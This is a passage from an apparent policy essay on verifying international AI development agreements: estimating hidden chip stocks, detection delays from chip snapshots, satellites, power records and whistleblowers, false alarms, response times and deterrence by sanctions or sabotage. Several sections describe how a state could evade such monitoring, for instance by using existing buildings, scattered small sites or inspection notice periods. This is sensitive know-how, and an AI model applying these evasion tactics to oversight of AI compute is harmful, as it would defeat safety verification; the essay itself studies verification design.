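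Another critic compared the hidden chips with the human brain, which by one common estimate performs about one petaFLOP/s. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would match more than a million brains, so the critic doubted that computing capacity would be a constraint. The project answered that 1.5 million was the figure before detection, and repeated that the purpose of Plan A's approach was to limit the spread of better algorithms. Neither point rebuts the comparison, which is still weak evidence about timing because nobody knows how to make a chip learn as efficiently as a brain.

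Some commenters instead thought the estimate was too pessimistic. One argued that two governments worried enough to sign such an agreement would probably not want a covert project, and that espionage would more likely than not expose one. This argument concerns the probability of cheating, not the number of chips a government could hide if it tried.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the objection that knowing where every AI chip is would require an Orwellian surveillance state. This dispute affects the estimate of hidden capacity, because a register that leaves out some owners to protect their privacy would leave more chips unaccounted for.

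### Chips that enter the total later

An estimate made on the day the agreement is signed can be too low if the violator adds chips afterwards or had been stockpiling them for longer than analysts assumed.

Secret production is the least immediate concern. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because such factories have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If the compute threshold were lower, simpler chips would suffice and a covert factory would be more feasible, but it would still be larger than the data centres that inspectors would have to find at that threshold.

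Under-reporting by a known factory would be easier. If China's chipmakers had failed to report a tenth of their output to date, the missing chips would equal about 90,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 32 days. Outside estimates of Chinese production are too imprecise to reveal a gap of that size. ChinaTalk's interval for that production is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, mostly because outsiders are unsure how fast the chips are.

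Stockpiling before an agreement is signed could matter more. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing capacity rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Buckley and Barnes report that the Chinese spy agency's campaign to acquire chips has been under way for at least two years. Its stated purpose is to overcome export controls, and their account does not suggest preparation for violating an AI agreement, but a government could later use the same channels and chips to violate one. If two years of preparation yielded twice as much as one, Plan A's range would become 0.2 to 2.8 percent.

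If inspectors controlled all new production after the agreement was signed, the hidden stock could only shrink, as chips failed. A loss of 10 percent a year would reduce 200,000 H100-equivalents to 118,000 in five years. Algorithmic progress of even 1.2-fold a year would more than make up for that loss.

Capacity in countries outside the agreement should be counted separately, because inspectors may know about it but have no access to it. ChinaTalk's largest category is computing that Chinese companies use remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that orders from that region have surged and that nobody knows how many chips Chinese firms have bought through subsidiaries there. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of long-distance communication delays. A reader disagreed and seems to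 be right, because the chips in a foreign data centre exchange most of their data with one another and little with China.

A violator that rented chips abroad would depend on their owner, who could see the electricity bill and cut off access. Analysts should therefore assign a lower probability of use to chips abroad than to chips in a government's own secret site. They should raise that probability if the host country has refused to join the agreement or if the violator's companies run the data centre.

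### Stating the result as a range

Since no single number for hidden capacity is defensible, it helps to ask how many hidden chips would make a run dangerously short, rather than how long a run would take on the hidden chips. If the other parties need at least 90 days to detect a run and respond, the critical number is how many chips it would take to finish the run in 90 days.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days | Share of 20 million |
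|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 1.6% |

Chip accounting can usefully indicate whether a government has hidden enough chips for the largest run, because that run needs 1.6 percent of the world's chips, which is close to the margin of error that Plan A's methods might achieve. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, needs only 320 chips, and no audit of 20 million chips will find the last 320. Parties to an agreement with that limit therefore have to assume that a determined government could hide enough chips for a prohibited run, and rely on finding the site or the people.

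The next step is to assign probabilities to different amounts of hidden capacity. The probabilities below are invented, and the amounts include only chips that a single project could use together.

| Usable hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Probability | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | – |
| 20,000 | 20% | 145 days | 1,450 days |
| 200,000 | 15% | 14 days | 145 days |
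| 1 million | 5% | 3 days | 29 days |

An analyst with these beliefs would report a 20 percent chance that the other party could complete 10^27 FLOP within 180 days, and a 5 percent chance that it could do so within 30 days. For 10^26 FLOP, the chances are 40 percent within 180 days and 20 percent within 30 days.

Averaging hidden capacity before calculating the training time would give a misleading answer. The average in the table is 84,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 345 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. A government that planned around 345 days would overlook a one-in-five chance that the run could take 145 days or less.

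The 60 percent chance of no hidden capacity combines a judgement about whether the other government would try to cheat with a judgement about how much it could hide if it did. Analysts should report the two separately. The overall chance that the government could complete 10^27 FLOP within 180 days using hidden capacity is 20 percent, but the chance is 50 percent if it has hidden any. A government deciding whether to sign needs both judgements. Inspection designers should use the 50 percent figure, because inspections exist for the case in which the other party cheats.

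## Estimating how long detection takes

The detection delay, D, is harder to calculate than a training time because it depends on how well one side hides and how hard the other side looks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes unauthorised AI development from unauthorised data centres, and an analyst has to estimate D separately for each. Inspectors know where the chips in a declared data centre are and have to find out what they computed, but they do not know that an undeclared data centre exists. A monitor attached to a declared chip does not help find a hidden one, and a satellite photograph of a declared site cannot show which program is running inside.

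### Snapshots and samples in declared data centres

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for declared chips, and later work builds on it. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would briefly pause the chip and copy the model weights in its memory. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would record only its hash, a short string calculated from the copy. Inspectors could later use the hash to check that the owner hands over the same copy, but they couldn't work out the weights from it.

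The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, listing the settings, the data in order and the weights at regular intervals. For each snapshot that inspectors find, the owner would have to supply a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat a few short segments and check that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. An exact match is impossible because small hardware errors make even identical runs diverge.

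Inspectors would check a random sample of chips in person. They would confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that an owner could not leave some off the list inspectors sample from.

The sample only has to include one chip that holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. If inspectors sample once per run, Shavit's formula for the number of chips they need, n, reduces to:

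n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that the run uses, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the run.

Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a month. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 10,000 chips will hold at least one snapshot of the secret run after 30 days. A chip chosen at random from the million therefore has a 0.95 percent chance of holding such a snapshot, and inspectors need to check 242 chips for a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

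Smaller runs need far larger samples. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90 percent chance of catching a 30-day run on H100s.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips to check per year, owner has 100,000 | Chips to check per year, owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The same formula, applied to today's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, gives about 150 inspectors for runs of 10^25 FLOP and 1,500 for runs of 10^24, the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft.

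These figures are for catching a run within a set period after it ends, when the owner may already have copied the weights. Inspectors can give warning only if they take samples while the run is under way, which Shavit's scheme also allows. If they check eight chips a day in the million-chip example, they have an even chance of drawing a chip with a snapshot from the run by day 17, and an 81 percent chance by day 30. At the speed assumed for the 289-day run above, the violator would have completed about 6 percent of 10^26 FLOP by day 17. If the violator used 100,000 chips instead, inspectors would have an even chance before the end of day 5, but the run would already be about 15 percent complete. Shavit calculates that spreading the work over fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, even for a run that lasts a hundred times as long.

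A snapshot also has to prove a violation, which it can't do if it is taken before the run crosses the limit, because the owner could claim that the run was about to stop. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit if inspectors want to catch a run earlier.

### What later schemes add and what nobody has built

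The least developed part of Shavit's scheme is the test of whether a transcript is genuine. A violator might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights, and researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Inspectors would have the advantage that the owner must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the inspectors will run.

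The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from climate models and other scientific programs. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, addresses such weaknesses by combining six largely independent methods, or "layers".

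| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs sealed enclosures and tests for faked records |
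| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources | Other parties cannot easily check the claims |

The sensor layer depends on the same kind of subtraction as a chip audit, so small errors can again hide a lot of computing. If power readings at a site with 100,000 chips are accurate only to within 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At the speed assumed for the 289-day run, 5,000 chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

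The first three layers are mostly plans. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, including designing the taps and sensors and building small computing clusters that both sides trust. Later work fills in some of the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash all the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it at a separate secure facility. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes drawing random samples from records the owner has already committed to, and repeating the computation on several different kinds of trusted machine.

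Simpler methods are available sooner but are easier to fool. Inspectors could classify a site's work from its power use and network traffic, although MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification warns that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a party trying to evade them. Even Harack and colleagues expect data-centre verification to take a few years of serious effort, so an analyst estimating D for an agreement that began in 2027 should give the first three layers little weight and rely on resident inspectors, staff and intelligence.

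### How the signs of a data centre fade with size

For undeclared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten compare what outsiders could observe at four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant, difficult to conceal | Other very large data centres, the biggest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide, plus factories and mines |
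| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be recognised by its heavy cooling on a small building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

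The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

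The threshold may also be too optimistic for some designs. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how its researchers find and measure AI data centres, reports that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips without obvious external cooling fans. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government trying to hide a site would look for such designs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

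Other sensors help mainly once there is a suspected site. Ground sensors that pick up vibration from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Thermal satellites can show whether a building is active. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows cooling systems and substations operating at a large bitcoin mine in Texas. The image shows that the computers were running but not what they were computing.

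An agreement could base its limits on what can be detected. Scher and colleagues consider starting with large clusters and lowering the threshold as intelligence services improve. They point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, a staged approach gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret sites.

### Finding large sites in practice

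Epoch AI's search for data centres is the best public test of how quickly outsiders can find large ones. Its researchers usually start with a company announcement, news story or social media post, then search satellite images of the area for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Building permits and air-quality permits for the generators often provide more detail.

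In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its database is weakest on sites below 100 megawatts, whereas Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 megawatts. The two results are compatible because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing which of the world's buildings to photograph.

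A long construction period gives searchers more chances to find a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. Free satellite images are detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings. A project that needs a gigawatt would therefore be visible for at least a year before it was complete, although it could start training in the first finished buildings. A 10-megawatt project in an existing factory might show little more than new cooling equipment.

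### Networks of small sites, and the people who run them

A violator could avoid large buildings by linking many small clusters. Under MIRI's proposed memory limit, a secret frontier-scale run would need five times as many sites as it would without the limit, and would cost nearly twice as much. MIRI estimates that it would need tens of thousands of sites.

With so many sites, detection depends on someone reporting the operation instead of on spotting a building. Technicians would have to visit every site to set up and maintain the equipment. If 5,000 of them took part and each had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the operation in a given month, other governments could expect a report every two months on average. The chance per person is invented, and many technicians might not know what the equipment was for. The first report might expose only one small cluster, and its owner could deny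 that it was part of anything larger. But MIRI expects that inspectors at one site might find evidence that led them to the rest.

The same approach applies to single hidden sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards for whistleblowers modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that asylum for whistleblowers and their families might encourage reports. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracing payments, since chips and other data-centre equipment are expensive, and tracking the relatively few experts who could contribute to such a project.

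Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a finding that developers of about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. Human sources may also become less useful, because a secret project will employ fewer people who could report it if AI systems take over most of the research.

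### From evidence to a length of time

To estimate D from such evidence, an analyst can start with the detection rate, m, in findings per month. If m is constant, the chance that the violation goes undetected for t months is e^(−mt), so the chance of detection within t months is 1 − e^(−mt).

| Detection rate per month | Average wait (months) | Found within 3 months | Found within 6 months | Found within 12 months |
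|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% | 95% | 99.8% |

At a detection rate of 0.2 per month, other governments discover half of all violations within three and a half months, but one in eleven is still secret after a year. A planner should therefore use the chance of detection by a particular date instead of the average wait.

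No one has measured m for hidden data centres, but Epoch AI's progress gives a crude benchmark. The share of computing capacity missing from its database fell from 85 to 54 percent in about 13 months, which corresponds to a rate of 0.035 a month and an average wait of over two years. The ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval give average waits of nine months and five and a half years. The comparison is loose because the world's stock of chips was also growing and most of the owners were not hiding. Epoch AI is also a small organisation that relies on public sources and commercial images, and an intelligence agency would have far more to work with.

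The rate also changes between stages of a project. To account for this, the analyst multiplies each stage's rate by its length and uses the sum in place of mt. The next table does this for the 18-month project with 10,000 H100-equivalents described earlier. The rates are invented, but they are higher for building work and the main run, which are easier to notice than planning or testing.

| Stage | Length (months) | Rate per month | Chance of a finding by the end of the stage |
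|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and chip diversion | 3 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Construction | 6 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Power connection and experiments | 3 | 0.05 | 59% |
| Main run | 4 | 0.15 | 78% |
| Post-training and testing | 2 | 0.05 | 80% |

If the violator skipped the six months of construction by using an existing building, the chance of a finding before the main run began would fall from 59 to 26 percent, and the chance of a finding at any point from 80 to 63 percent. Skipping construction shortens the breakout time and removes one of the best opportunities for detection.

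When the detection rate is uncertain, using its average overstates the chance of detection within a given time. Suppose an analyst thinks a hidden site is equally likely to be careless, with a detection rate of 0.35 a month, or careful, with a rate of 0.05. The chance of detection within a year is 98.5 percent for a careless site and 45 percent for a careful one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 72 percent. Using the average rate of 0.2 would give 91 percent. If a year of searching finds nothing, any site that does exist is probably a careful one, and the expected wait from then on is longer than it was at the start.

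### Why several sources may count as one

When sources are independent, their detection rates add up. If satellites would find a site at a rate of 0.1 a month, and whistleblowers and financial investigators at 0.05 each, the total is 0.2 a month. Two independent sources that each have a 60 percent chance of finding a site within a year have a combined chance of 84 percent. If both depend on the same clue, the combined chance is still 60 percent.

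Few sources of detection are independent of each other. Epoch AI's satellite searches usually follow a news report, so they add little for a site that nobody has written about. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual signs and power records as independent, since a building that looks normal might still draw unusual amounts of power. That seems right for a large disguised site, but both methods miss a very small site because of its size. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same staff, so a government can weaken both by recruiting only loyal people. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the chip features, taps and sensors would all miss an undeclared chip.

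An analyst can allow for this by asking what single circumstance would make each source fail. Sources that would fail under the same circumstance should count as one. In the example above, if the financial investigators act only on tips from whistleblowers, the total rate falls to 0.15 and the average wait rises from five months to almost seven.

### False alarms and the delay before a finding

The detection rate has to count findings that a government would act on, and most suspicious buildings never lead to one. Bayes' rule shows why. The chance that a flagged building is really a hidden data centre is:

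(h × r) ÷ (h × r + w × (1 − r))

Here r is the share of searched buildings that are hidden data centres, h is the chance that the test flags a hidden data centre, and w is the chance that it flags an ordinary building.

Suppose one hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents is among 10,000 buildings with similar cooling equipment. A satellite test flags 90 percent of real sites and 1 percent of ordinary buildings. Searchers then check the flagged buildings against electricity records, which correctly flag 90 percent of real sites and wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary buildings. Finally, they look for a human source, who would confirm 80 percent of real sites and wrongly identify 1 percent of ordinary buildings.

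| Evidence so far | Real sites expected | Ordinary buildings expected | Chance that a building is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Satellite test | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| And electricity records | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |
| And a human source | 0.65 | 0.05 | 93% |

More than 99 percent of the buildings flagged by the satellite test are not hidden sites, even though the test seems accurate, because it examines so many buildings. The three tests together provide strong evidence, but they have a 35 percent chance of missing the real site. The example also assumes that a hidden site exists. If the chance of that were only one in five, a building flagged by all three tests would have a 72 percent chance of being a hidden site.

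The electricity records help this much only if their errors are independent of the satellite test's. Cryptocurrency mines look like data centres from above and also draw steady power, so both tests would tend to flag them. If the electricity records also flagged half of the buildings that the satellite test wrongly flagged, about 50 false alarms would remain, and a building on the list would have less than a 2 percent chance of being the hidden site.

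False alarms take time to clear. Five teams that each need two weeks per building would take 40 weeks to check a list of 100 buildings. If electricity records first narrowed the list to six, the teams would finish in four weeks.

These delays can change the estimate considerably. Suppose genuine suspicions arise at a rate of 0.2 a month, half of them lead to a finding, and each investigation takes three months. Findings then occur at a rate of 0.1 a month, starting in the fourth month. The chance of a finding within a year is 59 percent, compared with 91 percent if every suspicion led immediately to a finding.

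Frequent false alarms can also help a violator directly. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a forum version of MIRI's overview, worried that automated inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating party could persuade the other side to disregard all alarms, including real ones.

### Inspection and secrecy

Governments and companies may reject faster or more thorough checks because inspectors with good access could pass secrets, such as a model's weights, training data and methods, to a rival. Baker and colleagues add that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. Shavit notes that in past arms control, very strict verification may have made states less likely to comply.

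Technical measures could let inspectors learn only whether a rule was broken. In Shavit's scheme, the owner at first hands over only hashes. The data later goes into a trusted cluster, a small set of machines with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and reports only whether the run passed. Owners who do not want inspectors in their buildings could remove any storage devices from the sampled chips and send the chips to a neutral site. To monitor research, Scher suggests using AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations, although inspectors would need to know that the AI was competent and that nobody had manipulated it.

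Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle replace the trusted cluster by letting the owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for long training runs, and MIRI's overview treats them as a fallback in case they mature. For now, both sides would have to trust the same machines and agree on who makes and guards them. Checks at agreed intervals would also lengthen D, since a snapshot can't be used as evidence until the cluster has processed it.

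These methods protect secrets only in declared data centres. Inspectors have to enter a suspected hidden site to check it, and if the suspicion is wrong, they may end up in an unrelated military laboratory. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so there is no record of how long such an inspection would take between rivals.

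## Adding response time and judging whether the warning is enough

Because a finding does not by itself stop a training run, an analyst also has to estimate the response time, L, to judge whether the finding came early enough.

### The parts of response time

The people who make a finding usually cannot order a response. Leaders and allies still have to confirm the finding, identify the violator, decide what to do and carry out the decision. An analyst should count each check, such as an inspection, in either D or L, because counting it in both makes the warning look shorter than it is.

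Confirmation takes longer if the accuser has been wrong before. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, describes how the United States lost credibility with its allies. The Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan but could not convince critics that the plant had been making weapons. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in any punishment.

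Attribution is difficult because a secret data centre could belong to the host government, a company acting alone or a foreign tenant. Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2021 that law-abiding states hesitate to accuse a country without proof, and that their rivals create just enough uncertainty to delay the accusation. A violator could add to the uncertainty by splitting a run among several firms and countries.

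The decision depends on how officials interpret the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's plan, notes that someone has to judge whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error or part of a secret project. In several of the failures the project imagines, the monitoring works but the responsible officials explain the alarm away. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. If one accused the other, the council would be unlikely to agree on a response, so the accuser would probably have to decide alone.

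The time the action itself takes depends on which response the government chooses, so L has no single value. The times in this table are invented.

| Response | Confirm (days) | Attribute (days) | Decide (days) | Act (days) | L (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that change the violator's policy | 14 | 14 | 30 | 180 | 238 |
| Restarting one's own programme | 14 | 7 | 14 | 60 | 95 |
| Strike on one hidden site | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
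| Remote shutdown of declared chips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden set of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Counting from the start of the run, sanctions would work only if the run were detected in the first 51 days, while a strike could still be in time if it were detected as late as day 259. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take 29 days, and the first three responses would all be too late. A remote shutdown would be fast enough, but it works only on chips that the violator has declared and fitted with the shutdown mechanism.

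Governments can shorten L by preparing. After the IAEA's finding on Iran in June 2025, Israel's prepared attack began within a day, while the referral to the Security Council took 15 months. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

### Iklé's argument about what follows detection

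Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the classic argument for studying responses. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961) brought the argument to a wider audience while governments were debating a nuclear test ban. According to Roberts, Iklé complained in the article that the debate was about how to detect violations, even though a violator has little reason to fear detection if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

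Iklé considered four consequences of a violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably not last without military measures behind them. The injured country might also decide that other policies mattered more than punishing a violation that had already succeeded.

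Restorative measures deter poorly because they leave a violator no worse off than it would have been without the agreement. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore favoured punitive measures that could leave the violator worse off in the long run. To make that threat believable, the injured country must be ready for what he called a double sacrifice: spending more on its own defence and risking a more intense arms race.

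Suppose a violator gains G if it succeeds and loses C if the other side stops and punishes it, which happens with probability p. A violator that cares only about the expected result will cheat if (1 − p)G is greater than pC. If the response is purely restorative, C is close to zero, and cheating is worthwhile even when p is 99 percent. To deter cheating, C must be more than a quarter of G if p is 80 percent, and more than G if p is 50 percent.

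Monitoring can also reduce G. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 US report, evaluates short-notice inspections by how much they raise the chance of detection and how much they lower the value of evasion to the violator. A government that has to use small, scattered sites to avoid inspectors gets a slower and more expensive run, even if nobody finds the sites.

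For prevention, p is the chance of a finding within the response window. Punishment can come later, so a late finding can still support deterrence unless the violator has gained so much from its new model that others no longer dare to punish it. That possibility is the main reason to doubt that deterrence would work for the most dangerous systems. A government that expected a decisive advantage could accept almost any penalty imposed afterwards.

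Looking back after forty years, Roberts found that governments had gained many tools Iklé had not foreseen, including specialised inspection bodies and a Security Council prepared to act on violations. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to influence North Korea's leaders in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But Roberts also found that states seldom act against violations that do not threaten them. Arab and other Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. A secret training run could similarly divide states between those that think a superintelligence would endanger everyone and those that see a contest between two great powers.

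### Inspections, sanctions and resuming development

NIPP (2021), a US security policy think tank, lists the responses governments can choose from after a violation. They range from doing nothing or renegotiating, through diplomatic pressure, sanctions and breaking a different limit in return, to military action. NIPP also asks what the violator could do to fend off or withstand each response, and an estimate of L should take this into account.

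A demand for inspection is the mildest of the active responses, and a refusal is itself evidence. But a demand does not stop the run, and it alerts the violator that others suspect the site. The violator can use the notice period to copy the weights and move them elsewhere. If a treaty allowed 24 days for disputes over access, as the Iran agreement did, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips could complete five-sixths of its run before the dispute had to be settled. Daley therefore calls for a rapid challenge process, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

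Sanctions are too slow to interrupt most runs on large clusters, so they are useful mainly as a deterrent. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans as ordinary pressure on states that stay outside the agreement or break it, and reserve disrupting prohibited projects for cases where that pressure fails. A government that has hidden several billion dollars' worth of chips has probably already accounted for the sanctions it expects.

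Resuming one's own programme is the AI equivalent of Iklé's restorative measures. As in Gan's model, it keeps the leader ahead only if detection and response together take less time than the violator needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months if the United States paused alone. A covert project with few chips would advance more slowly, giving the leader more time. But resuming would also start a race between two programmes, which is what the parties were trying to avoid if they signed because they feared losing control of AI.

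### Sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should rely on sabotage to deter each other. They named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that came close to dominating AI could expect its rivals to damage its project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres, so it would hold back or negotiate.

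*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model to test the most violent version of the idea. The model starts with a forecast of each country's computing capacity and of how quickly that capacity improves AI software. It then removes some of the capacity and calculates how much later the country would reach a chosen level of AI.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing capacity causes little delay, because the country installs more new chips every year. Attacking its chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. However, such an attack works best years in advance, when there is the least evidence to justify it, and much less well once the country has enough chips installed. Attacking both the factories and the existing capacity makes the delay shrink more slowly. But if the government then gave 90 percent of the surviving chips to its leading company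 for research, the country would recover most of the lost time.

According to the analysis, strikes on computing capacity would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, or at most three if they came in the last year before superintelligence. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets on the territory of a nuclear power. This would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more targets to hit and its forces are less able to operate far from home.

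These results apply to a country that is racing openly and still receiving new chips. Under a working agreement, a strike on a hidden site should cause a longer delay, because inspectors would control new production and the violator would have to assemble another secret stock of chips. The strike would also have one or a few targets instead of dozens. But the country might respond by leaving the agreement and using its declared chips, which would make the model's pessimistic results relevant again.

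Cyberattacks are less provocative and can be quick if the attacker has already broken into the system. But they are hard to repeat, because each attack reveals a weakness that the defender can fix. After a few attacks, the defender would probably disconnect its most important clusters from outside networks, and a covert project might do so from the start.

### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

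Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts, would deal with overt breakout by making declared data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips in both places would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. If the agreement collapsed, each side could disable or seize the other's new chips, an arrangement the project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

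Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects that staff about to lose a site would themselves destroy the chips, so both countries would lose the new chips but no missiles would land near either capital. The threat does not cover hidden chips, so Plan A relies on keeping the covert project too small to catch up.

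Forethought, which broadly sympathises with Plan A, doubts that the threat would work, for three reasons.

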